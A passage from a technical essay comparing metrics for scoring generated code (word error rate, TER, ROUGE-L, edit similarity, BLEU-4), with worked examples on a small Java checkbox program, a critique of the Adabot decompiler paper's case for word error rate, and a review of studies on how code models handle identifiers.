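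The effect depends on what counts as a token. Speech researchers usually split text at spaces. Splitting normally spaced Java the same way changes the scores to 16.7% for candidate A and 33.3% for both B and C. Candidate B improves because its second statement is now a single token, so moving it takes only one deletion and one insertion.

### Moved blocks and translation edit rate

Moving a block of k tokens can take up to 2k edits, k to delete it from one place and k to insert it in another. In the last section's example, swapping the two halves of a 100-token program with no repeated tokens still gave a BLEU-4 of 98.5, but the word error rate is 100%, the same as for an empty file. Real programs have a somewhat lower word error rate when their halves are swapped because brackets and semicolons in different statements can be paired with each other, as happened in candidate B.

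Leusch, Ueffing and Ney (2006) made the same criticism in *CDER* for translation, where reordered phrases are often correct. They wrote that BLEU penalises moved blocks severely and that word error rate penalises them even more. But their example shows that the length of the blocks matters. In a sentence about meeting at an airport at seven o'clock, the time and the place have changed positions. The edit distance is six against a nine-token reference, which gives a word error rate of 67%. The blocks are only two or three words long, so no run of four words survives and BLEU-4 without smoothing is zero. Most statements in code are longer than these blocks, which is why BLEU-4 is so lenient towards candidate B.

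Translation edit rate (TER) adds block moves, or shifts, to the permitted edits. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006) define it in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* as the number of insertions, deletions, substitutions and shifts, divided by the average length of the references. A shift moves any run of words any distance and counts as one edit. Candidate B needs one shift, so its TER is 1/14, or 7.1%. Candidates A and C need no shifts, so their TERs equal their word error rates of 7.1% and 14.3%.

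Finding the best set of shifts is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly for long texts. TER software therefore approximates by trying possible shifts, keeping the one that most reduces the ordinary edit distance, and repeating until no shift helps. It then adds the remaining edit distance to the number of shifts. CDER avoids the approximation by letting a candidate word be used several times or not at all, though every reference word must still be accounted for exactly once. An exact answer then takes about as much computation as ordinary edit distance. On candidate B, CDER finds three jumps between blocks, for a score of 21.4%.

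TER has the opposite weakness to word error rate when applied to code. It always counts a swap of two statements as one edit, whether the statements are independent or, as in candidate B, the new order stops the program from compiling. Snover and colleagues called the fixed weight of one "somewhat arbitrary" and thought that other weights might agree better with human judgement.

They also proposed a human-targeted version, HTER, in which a fluent speaker makes the fewest edits needed for the system's output to read well and have the right meaning. The edited text then becomes the reference. In a test on 100 Arabic sentences translated by two systems, the average edit rate was 49.6% against the closest of four ordinary references and 33.5% against the edited one. Substitutions fell most, probably because the editors accepted many synonyms.

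A renamed variable is the closest thing code has to a synonym. Under HTER, candidate C would need no edits and score zero, while A and B would each need one. This ranks the candidates correctly, and HTER is the only measure here that gives the correct program a perfect score. But it requires human labour. The editors took three to seven minutes per sentence, and repairing a program while preserving as much of it as possible would often take longer.

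### Edit similarity

Word error rate counts a nearly correct name as a full error. Leusch and colleagues tried to fix this by making the penalty for a substitution depend on spelling, so that replacing "talk" with "talks" counts as 0.20 of an error instead of 1. But similar spelling doesn't guarantee similar meaning, and the same rule counts replacing "understanding" with "misunderstanding" as only 0.19 of an error.

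Edit similarity goes further and ignores tokens altogether:

```text
edit similarity = 1 − (character edit distance / length of the longer text)
```

The result always falls between 0 and 100%, and swapping the two texts doesn't change it. *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* (Dibia, Fourney and colleagues, 2022) uses this formula to estimate the effort a programmer would need to correct the code.

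With normal spacing and a line break, the checkbox program has 49 characters. Changing `getHeight` to `getGraphics` takes seven character edits and makes the text two characters longer, so candidate A scores 1 − 7/51, or 86.3%. Candidate B needs 34 edits and scores 30.6%. Candidate C changes `obj` to `box` twice, at three edits each, so it scores 1 − 6/49, or 87.8%.

Edit similarity therefore ranks the correct program first, but only because `box` is short. If the model had named the variable `checkBox`, which many programmers would prefer, the score would fall to 72.9%, well below candidate A's, while the word error rate would still be 14.3%. Calling a nonexistent method, `getHeights`, would give an edit similarity of 98.0%. A wrong number can also score highly. Writing `int width = 6400;` instead of `int width = 640;` gives an edit similarity of 94.1%, while the word error rate is 20% because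 one of the five tokens is wrong.

Edit similarity counts spaces as characters, so indenting the second line of an otherwise perfect copy by four spaces lowers its score to 92.5%. The word error rate stays at zero when the code is split into tokens by Java's rules. *CoRoVA* standardises white space before calculating edit similarity and exact match, so that both mainly reflect the code itself.

### ROUGE-L

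ROUGE-L, which Lin and Och introduced for translation, also compares whole sequences in order. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference of m tokens and a candidate of n tokens, the share of the reference covered is LCS/m and the share of the candidate covered is LCS/n. The balanced form of ROUGE-L is the harmonic mean of the two:

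```text
ROUGE-L = 2 × LCS / (m + n)
```

An example used to argue for ROUGE-L over n-gram matching compares the candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" with the reference "police killed the gunman". Both candidates share three words and one two-word run with the reference, so a BLEU score based on single words and pairs gives them the same score. ROUGE-L gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.5. Word error rate separates them more clearly, at 25% and 100%.

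ROUGE-L is closely related to edit distance. If substitutions aren't allowed, the only way to turn one text into the other is to delete every token outside the common subsequence and insert the ones that are missing. The number of edits is:

```text
d = m + n − 2 × LCS
```

ROUGE-L therefore equals 1 − d/(m + n). Unlike in word error rate, a wrong token counts as two edits, a deletion and an insertion, and the denominator is the combined length. In candidate B, the longest common subsequence has eight tokens, so d is 28 − 16, or 12, compared with an ordinary edit distance of eight.

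The same formula can be applied to characters, and it is easy to confuse with edit similarity. RapidFuzz, a widely used software library for comparing text, has a function called `ratio`. Its documentation describes the result as a normalised similarity based on insertions and deletions, which RapidFuzz's *Levenshtein module* calculates as one minus the distance divided by the sum of the two lengths. A researcher who expects the formula for edit similarity will get different numbers:

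| Candidate | WER | TER | ROUGE-L | Edit similarity | `ratio` on characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong method) | 7.1% | 7.1% | 92.9% | 86.3% | 88.0% |
| B (statements swapped) | 57.1% | 7.1% | 57.1% | 30.6% | 65.3% |
| C (correct) | 14.3% | 14.3% | 85.7% | 87.8% | 91.8% |

The two character measures are close for wrong names but differ by almost 35 points for candidate B. Papers that report edit similarity should therefore give the formula, and it should match the software. The formula printed in *Balancing Latency and Accuracy of Code Completion via Local-Cloud Model Cascading* is almost certainly a misprint. It subtracts the distance from 1 before dividing by the length, so a perfect copy of the checkbox program would score about 2%.

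### Where researchers use edit similarity

*Green AI* (2026), a study of the energy use of code completion, cites a literature review that found edit similarity, exact match, BLEU and two measures for ranked lists of suggestions among the most common metrics in the field. *Seed-Coder* (2025), a report on a family of code models, gives exact match and edit similarity scores for single lines in Python, TypeScript, C# and Java. Wang and colleagues treat exact match as their main result and edit similarity as secondary, and score only the first non-comment line the model writes.

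Several papers also score names separately, which partly offsets the weight text measures give to punctuation. Dai and colleagues report the share of predicted identifiers that are correct and the share of the reference's identifiers that the model found. *Better Call Grep* (2026) calculates edit similarity for the code and again for its identifiers, which it treats as a set, so their order doesn't count. Candidate B would get a perfect score on such a measure because it contains all the right names.

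There are two main arguments for comparing text instead of running the code. The first is practical. *In Line with Context* (2026) avoids execution because completion tasks taken from whole projects have complicated structures and dependencies, and because it found that execution scores varied considerably from run to run. The second is that the wording itself matters. *Green AI* accepts that text measures may seem too strict because working code can use different names, but argues that new code in an existing project should follow that project's naming conventions. It also argues that faulty code that is similar to the reference can still save a developer some typing.

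The argument about conventions is reasonable for methods and classes that other files use. It is weaker for local variables, which are more numerous in longer completions, because a project may have no convention that favours `obj` over `box`. *Impact-driven Context Filtering For Cross-file Code Completion* (2025) runs unit tests on whole functions in the RepoEval benchmark, but uses exact match and edit similarity for everything else, including whole functions in the CrossCodeLongEval benchmark. Different but sensible variable names throughout a function would therefore not lower a model's score on the RepoEval functions, but could lower it considerably on the CrossCodeLongEval ones.

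## The 2019 decompiler experiment and its case for word error rate

The main subject of Li and colleagues' paper, posted in August 2019, is Adabot, a system that treats decompilation as translation from one language to another. Ordinary decompilers follow fixed rules and can fail on a compiled file that is damaged or deliberately scrambled. A model that has learned statistical patterns might still make a good guess. Li and colleagues argue for word error rate in one short section, using the scores of the systems they trained as evidence.

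### Programs from two templates

They found no public collection of Java source code paired with its bytecode (the compiled form), so they built one. They collected the names of classes and methods from Oracle's documentation for the Java 11 library, kept the methods that also existed in their own installation, and put each one into one of two templates. The template for static methods, which a program can call without creating an object, contains a single call. The other template creates an object and then calls the method on it. Apart from the enclosing class and its one method, named `function`, it looks like this:

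```java
LibraryClass obj = new LibraryClass();
obj.libraryMethod(...);
```

They compiled every program and discarded the ones that failed, which left 18,420. The checkbox program follows the same pattern.

This design matters for the argument about metrics because the programs differ only in which library method they call, and on which class. The object is always `obj`, the enclosing method is always `function`, and the statements always come in the same order. A correct answer with a renamed variable, like candidate C, could arise only if a model departed from a template it had seen thousands of times. The compiled file contains the class and method names, so the task is closer to finding two names in a long file and copying them into the right places than to decompiling a real program. Li and colleagues planned to move on to longer and more varied snippets.

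### Two models and two versions of the data

The "redundant" version of the data consists of the full programs. For the "purified" version, Li and colleagues removed most of the structural units from the bytecode and source code, leaving mainly the identifiers.

They trained two kinds of model on each version, a recurrent network and a Transformer. The recurrent network reads its input one unit at a time, keeps a running summary, and uses an attention mechanism to draw on particular parts of the input. The Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, relies on attention alone and can relate any two parts of the input directly. They trained each model for about 20 passes through the data and scored its final state.

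| System | BLEU-4 (higher is better) | WER (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, redundant data | 94.50 | 2.65% |
| Transformer, purified data | 92.30 | 3.48% |
| Recurrent model, purified data | 91.50 | 3.87% |
| Recurrent model, redundant data | 27.80 | 65.53% |

The two models performed almost equally well on the purified data, but the recurrent one did far worse on the full programs. Li and colleagues attributed this to the length of the bytecode, which averaged about 400 units. In a recurrent network, the training signal fades as it passes back through a long sequence, so the model may never learn to connect a name early in the input with its place in the output.

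The Transformer scored slightly better on the full programs than on the purified ones. The full programs include template text that never changes, and a model that has memorised the template gets those tokens right every time, so the higher score doesn't mean that the Transformer recovered more names.

The scores also don't show how many of the recovered programs were correct. The references printed in the paper have about 20 tokens each, so a word error rate of 2.65% is roughly half an error per program. About half of the programs would be faulty if each faulty one had a single error, but only about 5% would be if each had 11, as some of the printed failures do.

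### Word segmentation and noise

Li and colleagues also compared two ways of splitting the text before training. On purified data, the Transformer had a BLEU-4 score of 92.30 and a word error rate of 3.48% when they split the text at spaces, and a BLEU-4 score of 87.15 and a word error rate of 5.74% when they used subwords. They explained that programming languages have a small vocabulary that a model can learn completely, so it doesn't need to build unfamiliar words from pieces.

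That was close to true of their data, in which nearly every name comes from one library. It isn't true of code in general, because programmers constantly invent names. *Big Code != Big Vocabulary* (2020) notes that many kinds of model can't predict an identifier absent from their training data. Its own subword model did better at code completion in Java, C and Python than neural models with a fixed vocabulary. Later models for code also use subwords. Still, the worry about breaking up names was partly justified. *TokDrift* tested rewrites that change how a tokenizer splits a program but not what the program does, such as adding a space or changing the style of capitals. The most accurate model in the test, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, switched between right and wrong answers on 6.09% of the inputs that these rewrites altered.

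Li and colleagues also don't say whether they joined the subwords back into whole words before scoring. If they didn't, the two systems had references with different numbers of tokens, so their scores are not comparable on either measure.

To test fault tolerance, the researchers randomly replaced two-byte units of the bytecode with one of two meaningless values. Every unit had the same chance of being replaced, which ranged from 1% to 20% across tests. At 20%, the Transformer lost 3.14 points of BLEU-4 on the purified data and 6.04 on the full programs, while the recurrent model lost 30.27 on the purified data. They left out the recurrent model on full programs because it had already failed without noise. These results are good evidence that the Transformer was more robust. The researchers also claim an advantage over rule-based decompilers but give no scores for one.

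### The argument

Set out as a series of claims, the case for word error rate runs as follows:

1. Translation models learn the structure of a snippet better than its lexicon.
2. A measure of their output should therefore respond to identifiers and to the overall structure, whereas BLEU-4 responds only to short groups of words.
3. Decompilation has one true answer. Word error rate compares a candidate with one reference, and BLEU-4 compares it with several.
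4. Substitutions, insertions and deletions can all damage a program, and word error rate counts all of them.

Li and colleagues concluded that word error rate is the more sensitive and informative measure, and so the more suitable one for decompilation.

Even if models do learn structure better than names, this seems to favour BLEU-4. Most errors would then be wrong names in otherwise correct code, like the one in candidate A. That error lowered candidate A's BLEU-4 by 21.7 points but raised its word error rate by only 7.1 points. Word error rate gives identifiers no special weight. It does penalise out-of-order statements more than BLEU-4 does, as in candidate B, but order is part of the structure that the models supposedly get right.

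The claim about references is mistaken, because BLEU accepts one reference or several. Post notes that translation researchers usually have only one, and Li and colleagues calculated BLEU-4 for their own systems on data with one source program per compiled file. BLEU-4 also responds to all three types of error, through its precisions and brevity penalty, so word error rate is not unique in this respect.

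That leaves the claim that word error rate is more sensitive, which can be checked against the paper's own results.

### Testing the claim of greater sensitivity

Li and colleagues based this claim on the recurrent model's failure on the full programs, where BLEU-4 was 27.80 and word error rate was 65.53%. A perfect BLEU-4 score is 100 and a perfect word error rate is 0, so the model fell 72.20 points short on the first measure and 65.53 points short on the second. By this simple comparison, the failure looks slightly worse on BLEU-4.

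The two measures rank the four systems identically. From the best system to the worst, BLEU-4 falls by 66.7 points and word error rate rises by 62.9, so BLEU-4 is more sensitive in absolute terms. Word error rate is more sensitive in relative terms, because it grows about 25-fold, from 2.65% to 65.53%, while the shortfall in BLEU-4 (100 minus the score) grows about 13-fold, from 5.5 to 72.2.

Several smaller differences in the paper can be compared in the same way. In the table, the noise-free scores are the baseline for the noise tests.

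| Change | Fall in BLEU-4 | Rise in WER | Growth in BLEU-4 shortfall | Growth in WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purified data: Transformer to recurrent model | 0.80 | 0.39 | 1.10× | 1.11× |
| Transformer: redundant to purified data | 2.20 | 0.83 | 1.40× | 1.31× |
| Transformer, purified: 20% noise | 3.14 | 1.64 | 1.41× | 1.47× |
| Transformer, purified: spaces to subwords | 5.15 | 2.26 | 1.67× | 1.65× |
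| Transformer, redundant: 20% noise | 6.04 | 3.07 | 2.10× | 2.16× |
| Recurrent model, purified: 20% noise | 30.27 | 20.02 | 4.56× | 6.17× |
| Recurrent model: purified to redundant data | 63.70 | 61.66 | 8.49× | 16.93× |

BLEU-4 changes by more points than word error rate in every row, and by about twice as many wherever both systems work well. The two measures grow by nearly the same factor until the errors become very large. Word error rate's advantage in growth comes almost entirely from the recurrent model's two worst results.

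The arithmetic of the two measures accounts for this pattern. Suppose a long program has a small share of wrong tokens, e, and that they are far apart. Word error rate is then simply e. Each wrong token spoils ten n-grams, from one 1-gram up to four 4-grams, so the four precisions are roughly:

```text
p1 ≈ 1 − e
p2 ≈ 1 − 2e
p3 ≈ 1 − 3e
p4 ≈ 1 − 4e

BLEU-4 / 100 ≈ 1 − (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)e / 4 = 1 − 2.5e
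```

The last line holds because the geometric mean of numbers close to 1 is close to their ordinary average. Each point of word error rate should therefore lower BLEU-4 by about 2.5 points. In the three systems that worked, the drop was between 2.1 and 2.2 points per point of word error rate, probably because some of the wrong tokens were adjacent and shared n-grams.

This can't continue as errors mount, because BLEU-4 can drop by at most 100 points and a new error often affects n-grams that are already wrong. For the model that failed, BLEU-4 dropped only 1.1 points per point of word error rate. BLEU-4's shortfall from 100 starts larger and has less room to grow, so it increases 13-fold while word error rate increases 25-fold.

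### A failure, word by word

The paper prints four outputs of the recurrent model on the full programs. They are identical, although the references are for different classes and methods. The model had learned the template and wrote a program about `SynthTreeUI`, a class that draws tree-shaped lists on the screen, whatever bytecode it was given.

In the first pair, the original program calls the `enable` method of a menu item. Li and colleagues print both texts without brackets or semicolons, and the class name runs into the following `obj`. Each column below, read downwards, is one of the two texts:

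| Part of the program | Reference | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Class line | `class javax swing JMenuItem enable` | `class javax swing plaf synth SynthTreeUI getClass` |
| Method line | `public static void function` | the same |
| Variable | `javax swing JMenuItem obj` | `javax swing plaf synth SynthTreeUI obj` |
| New object and call | `new javax swing JMenuItemobj enable .` | `new javax swing plaf synth SynthTreeUIobj notify .` |

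If the final full stop is a separate token, the reference has 19 tokens and the candidate 25. The words `plaf synth` appear three times in the candidate and never in the reference, which makes six insertions. The class name is wrong in three places and the method name in two, which makes five substitutions. The word error rate is 11/19, or 57.9%. For BLEU-4, the precisions are 14/25, 10/24, 7/23 and 4/22, and the score is 33.7.

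The paper's spacing makes it unclear whether the full stop is part of the word before it. If it is, the reference has 18 tokens, the word error rate is 61.1% and BLEU-4 is 34.6. Compared with counting the full stop as a separate token, this makes the candidate look worse by one measure and better by the other.

These scores are fairly typical of the full set. Pooling all four printed pairs gives a word error rate of 63.3% and a BLEU-4 of 28.4 if the full stop is counted as a separate token, or 66.7% and 29.1 if it is attached to the preceding word. The reported scores for the whole test set were 65.53% and 27.80, so the model probably gave much the same answer to every input.

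Missing punctuation affects the scores far more than the full stop does. When the reference and the candidate are put back into the template and split by Java's own rules, they have 34 and 42 tokens respectively. There are again 11 errors, but most of the added brackets, dots and semicolons match, so the word error rate drops to 32.4% and BLEU-4 rises to 60.7. By either measure, a model that ignored its input would appear to have recovered a good part of the program.

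Word error rate did make the failure more obvious in one sense. A rate of 65.53% looks bad to any reader, while a BLEU-4 of 27.80 looks respectable to anyone who knows the measure from translation. The system that Post scored in 12 language directions got between 16.9 and 36.4 with a standard way of splitting the text. But this difference comes from what readers are used to. With either measure, scoring one fixed program against every reference as a baseline would have shown that the recurrent model did no better than that program.

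### No outside standard

A measure's sensitivity is better judged by whether differences between systems stand out from random variation than by how large those differences are. Multiplying every score by ten would enlarge the differences without making the measure more useful. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) divide the spread of scores across a group of models by the amount that a single model's score fluctuates near the end of its training. They used this ratio to study whether a ranking of small models would hold for larger ones. Neither the spread nor the fluctuation was a good predictor alone, but the ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with how often the rankings agreed.

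Their results also show that one measure can be more sensitive than another on the same task. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8 when they replaced the share of solutions that pass tests with a measure of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

The same test isn't possible with the Adabot results, because Li and colleagues report only one score per system, with no repeated runs or earlier states of the models. Random variation might be larger than the gap between the Transformer and the recurrent model on purified data, which was 0.80 points of BLEU-4 or 0.39 points of word error rate. The recurrent model's collapse on the full programs is too large to be noise, but it shows clearly in both measures.

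A sensitive measure is also of little use if it responds to the wrong things. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) checked translation metrics against human ratings of 6,530 pairs of systems. When two systems differed by 2.34 BLEU points, BLEU and the human raters agreed on the better one about 80% of the time. COMET-22, a newer metric, reached the same agreement with a difference of only 0.56 points. BLEU scores therefore had to differ by about four times as much to give the same information, and BLEU never reached 90% agreement, however large the difference. The paper advises against rescaling one metric to match another, because metrics differ in how often they are right as well as in the size of their scores.

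Li and colleagues had no comparable standard to check the scores against. They didn't ask programmers to rate the output, and they didn't compile or run it, although every original program in their data had compiled. They mention exact match and execution accuracy as measures from earlier work but report neither. Exact match would have suited this dataset unusually well, because the templates leave little room for a correct program to differ from its reference. It would also have shown how many programs the Transformer recovered perfectly. Without such a standard, their experiment could show that word error rate and BLEU-4 give different numbers, but not which better reflects a decompiler's quality.

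A two-page version of the paper appeared in April 2020 among the student abstracts of AAAI, a major AI conference. Li and colleagues kept both measures and the same scores but left out the argument that word error rate is better, possibly for lack of space. Word error rate did not catch on in decompilation research, as Kohli and colleagues' count of metrics suggested. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) examined 116 studies that apply machine learning to decompilation, and word error rate is not among the measures that at least two of them used.

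## Do code models learn structure better than names?

*Adabot* bases its argument for word error rate on the claim that models learn the structure of code better than its lexicon. There is good evidence that older models made most of their mistakes on names. But as the previous section noted, this pattern seems to favour BLEU-4, and it is an even stronger reason to score names separately.

### The entropy figures

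Li and colleagues supported the claim with figures from information theory. The entropy of a text is the average number of bits it takes to identify a word. It is low when a few words dominate and highest when every word in the vocabulary is equally common. Redundancy is the proportion by which entropy falls short of that maximum.

| Text | Entropy (bits) | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Printed English | 11.82 | 0.09 |
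| Java source code | 6.41 | 0.40 |
| Java bytecode | 5.31 | 0.28 |

An entropy of 6.41 bits is equivalent to choosing among 85 equally likely words, and 11.82 bits to choosing among about 3,600. Li and colleagues added that keywords make up 0.4% of the vocabulary but contribute about 9% of the redundancy. They reasoned that the structure would be easy for a model to learn, because it recurs in every sample, and that the names would be harder to extract.

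The comparison isn't fair, because the English figure comes from Claude Shannon's 1951 study of ordinary printed text, while the Java figures come from programs that all follow one of two templates. Words such as `static`, `void` and `function` occur in every program, which would lower the entropy of any language. Word frequencies also show only which words are easy to guess, not whether a model has learned them.

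The experiment gives more direct evidence, but only about the recurrent network, which reproduced the template with the wrong names. The Transformer, by Li and colleagues' account, learned both the template and the names. The recurrent network may have had trouble copying names from the bytecode. Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, note that purely recurrent networks are limited at copying because their memory has a fixed size. The recurrent network in *Adabot* also had attention, so this limit is at most part of the explanation.

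### How predictable names are

Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, measured how predictable ordinary code is. They trained n-gram models, which guess each token from the few before it, on 90% of a body of text and tested them on the rest. Their measure, cross-entropy, is the average number of bits of surprise per token:

```text
cross-entropy = average of −log2(p)

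p = the probability the model gave to the token that came next
```

For English, cross-entropy fell from about 10 bits with no context to just under 8 bits with long contexts. For ten Java projects it was far lower, sometimes below 2 bits, equivalent to choosing among fewer than four equally likely tokens.

Hindle and colleagues tested whether Java's simple grammar could explain all of this by training a model on one project and testing it on the others. A model that had learned only grammar would do equally well on any project, because the grammar is the same everywhere. But each project was more predictable from its own code than from another project's, which suggests that the models had also learned local names and habits. Their models could also correctly suggest tokens other than Java keywords about half the time.

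Rahman, Palani and Rigby (2019), in *Natural Software Revisited*, thought syntax had inflated these results. When they removed separators, operators and keywords, the remaining code was only slightly more predictable than English. A summary of the study, *Is Code Really More 'Natural' Than English?*, puts the difference between Java and technical discussions on the programmers' website Stack Overflow at about 10% to 20%. The study covered 134 projects in seven programming languages.

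Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu (2018), in *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, found nearly the reverse. With a recurrent network as the model, Java tokens were about 4.3 bits more predictable than English words. When they removed punctuation, operators and most keywords from the Java, and punctuation and function words such as "the" from the English, the gap grew to about 6.6 bits. The results probably disagree partly because removing function words makes English much harder to predict, and Rahman and colleagues describe removing syntax only from the code.

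Li and colleagues' premise compares names with the rest of the code, so it depends little on whether names in code are more predictable than English words. The evidence on that comparison is consistent. Casalnuovo and colleagues found that names and literals were harder to predict than Java code as a whole. When they gave a larger network the syntax tree as well, the grammar completely determined 23.4% of Java tokens, mainly brackets and dots, compared with about 5% for English.

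Some names are easier to predict than others. Casalnuovo and colleagues tested a cache, a second n-gram model built from the most recent 5,000 tokens. Programmers invent a name and then use it repeatedly in the same place, so the cache made Java about 1.2 bits more predictable, but it didn't help with English. Hellendoorn and Devanbu extended the idea in 2017 with several nested caches. Names from the Java library are also easier to predict, since programmers tend to use them in the same sequences. Rahman and colleagues found that these sequences were significantly more predictable than English. All the varying names in the *Adabot* data come from that library, but each program makes only one call, so there were no sequences to learn.

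The clearest evidence that code models learn structure better than names comes from code completion. *Multi-task Learning based Pre-trained Language Model for Code Completion* (2020) compares its own model, CugLM, with an earlier model that builds names from subwords. It reports how often each predicted the next token correctly in 200 Java files.

| Type of token | Share of tokens | CugLM | Subword model |
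|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | 29.0% | 48.5% | 42.3% |
| Keywords | 7.7% | 86.8% | 72.6% |
| Operators | 3.8% | 85.7% | 76.9% |
| Punctuation | 32.0% | 87.4% | 90.3% |

About three quarters of CugLM's errors were in identifiers. Some were unavoidable, because the model's vocabulary contained only the 50,000 most frequent tokens, and one Java token in ten was outside it. The subword model had no such limit, yet it was still less than half as accurate on identifiers as on punctuation.

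### What probing finds

*A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (Anand, Verma and colleagues, 2024) looks for signs of what models have learned in their attention weights, which show how much a model draws on each token when it processes another. The study compares these weights with the real relations between tokens in 3,000 Python programs, using models with between 110 million and 3.7 billion parameters.

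The models' attention patterns captured 30% to 40% of grammatical relations and about half of data-flow relations, which link variables whose values depend on each other. The models encoded relations among keywords, operators and brackets, and relations among identifiers, but largely missed those between the two groups. For example, `x` is two steps from `if` in the syntax tree of `if x:`, but three steps away in `if x == y:`. The models' internal representations didn't contain enough information to distinguish such small differences in distance.

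The relations that the models captured best were between names, so these results don't fit a simple division between well-learned structure and badly learned names. But attention is only indirect evidence of what a model has learned. Larger models captured fewer relations even though they did better on benchmarks, so a model may encode relations that don't show up in its attention weights. The results also depend on which weights are counted. Earlier studies ignored weights below 0.3, which excluded more than 99.5% of them, while Anand and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.05.

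What a model attends to also depends on its task. Haji Mohammadkhani, Tantithamthavorn and Hemmati (2022), in *Explaining Transformer-based Code Models*, studied CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. The models concentrated on the method's name and inputs when they wrote documentation, and gave more attention to syntax when they translated Java into C#.

### Swapped and missing names

A more direct test is to change the names in a program and observe what a model does. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, using Python because it lets a program redefine built-in functions. Normally `len` returns the length of a value and `print` displays a value, so `print(len(x))` displays the length of `x`. If the program first swaps the two names, the correct code becomes `len(print(x))`.

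They prepared 1,000 Python functions in this way, each with two built-in names swapped. They then compared the probabilities that models gave to the correct code and to code that used the names as usual, which the swap had made incorrect. Every model preferred the incorrect version every time, and in the GPT-3 and OPT families, larger models preferred it more strongly. Chat models, which had to choose between the two versions, did only a little better. Anthropic's Claude models chose correctly 10% to 18% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so less than 4% of the time.

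Both versions have the same structure, so the error is entirely in the names. This is weaker support for the premise than it looks, because the models are more than three years old and real programs rarely swap built-in functions. The models also chose names that would have been right in almost any other program, so they weren't bad at names in general.

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, tested whether models need names to understand code. They asked four models to predict the output of 96 solutions to programming contest problems, then replaced the names in four ways and asked again. The new names were numbered placeholders such as `var1`, strings of look-alike characters, terms from an unrelated field such as medicine, or misleading descriptions, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers. Renaming doesn't change what a program does. The table shows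 the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Original | Numbered | Look-alike | Unrelated field | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Accuracy fell in every case, although DeepSeek V3 lost very little except with look-alike names. Look-alike names lowered accuracy the most for all four models, and misleading names lowered it much less. Part of the loss therefore probably came from difficulty telling the names apart, which a human reader would also have, rather than from the names no longer conveying their meaning.

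Familiar names may also help a model recall an answer it has seen before. Le and colleagues gave the programs new inputs and counted how often a model returned the answer for the old inputs. Llama 4 Maverick did this nine times with the original names, five times with look-alike names and three times with misleading ones.

Names mattered more when the models had to explain what a program was for. On a set of ordinary Python classes, GPT-4o's score for summaries fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100 after renaming, and DeepSeek V3's fell from 87.7 to 76.7. GPT-4o recognised a Minesweeper game from the original code, but without the names it described the code line by line. On contest solutions, where most names were already just one or two letters long, no model lost more than six points.

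Two papers from 2026 suggest the same thing. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, a case study, found that Claude Opus 4.6 kept plausible but wrong names when it reconstructed deliberately obscured code. *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* concludes from earlier studies that models rely on names and memorised patterns.

The evidence that recent models rely on names to understand code is stronger than the evidence that their own errors are mostly in names. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies sorts errors in newly written code by token type, as the 2020 completion study did. Relying on names can cause errors when the names are misleading, but it should usually help in Java decompilation because class and method names survive compilation.

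### When every name is wrong

In the extreme case of the premise, a model reproduces the structure of the checkbox program perfectly and gets all five identifiers wrong:

```java
Random rng = new Scanner ( ) ;
input . nextInt ( ) ;
```

The word error rate is 5/14, or 35.7%. The n-gram precisions are 9/14, 5/13, 2/12 and 0/11. The last is zero because every run of four tokens in the program contains a name. BLEU-4 is therefore zero without smoothing, and 20.8 with SacreBLEU's default smoothing. BLEU-4 makes this model look much worse than word error rate does.

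A rigid template keeps word error rate even lower. With its package names and outer wrapping, the checkbox program has 35 tokens. Only seven of them depend on the bytecode: `javax`, `swing` and `JCheckBox`, which each occur twice, and `getHeight`. A model that memorised the template and got all seven wrong would have a word error rate of 20%. Its BLEU-4 would be 54.1, which is also too good a score for a program that contains nothing specific to the original.

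If all the errors are substitutions, word error rate is a weighted average of two error rates:

```text
WER = s × (share of names wrong) + (1 − s) × (share of other tokens wrong)

s = the share of the reference's tokens that are names
```

When everything except the names is right, word error rate can't exceed s, the share of tokens that are names. In the 2020 completion data, s was 29% for Java and 17% for TypeScript. In Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues' Java test sets, it was about 34%, counting type names. The better a model is at structure, the closer it comes to this case, in which most of the formula has nothing to measure.

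The average can also make very different models look alike. If names make up 29% of tokens, as in the Java figure, a model that gets 40% of names wrong and nothing else has a word error rate of 11.6%. A model that gets 10% of names and 12% of all other tokens wrong has a word error rate of 11.4%. The first would often call the wrong methods, and the second would produce code full of syntax errors.

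### Scoring names separately

If models are weakest at names, it makes sense to score names separately. An identifier-only error rate applies the usual formula to only the identifiers in both texts. The checkbox reference becomes `JCheckBox obj JCheckBox obj getHeight`, so each wrong name adds 20 percentage points to the error rate.

| Candidate | WER | Identifiers only | Identifiers only, local variables standardised |
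|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong method) | 7.1% | 20% | 20% |
| B (statements swapped) | 57.1% | 60% | 60% |
| C (correct, variable renamed) | 14.3% | 40% | 0% |
| Every name wrong | 35.7% | 100% | 80% |

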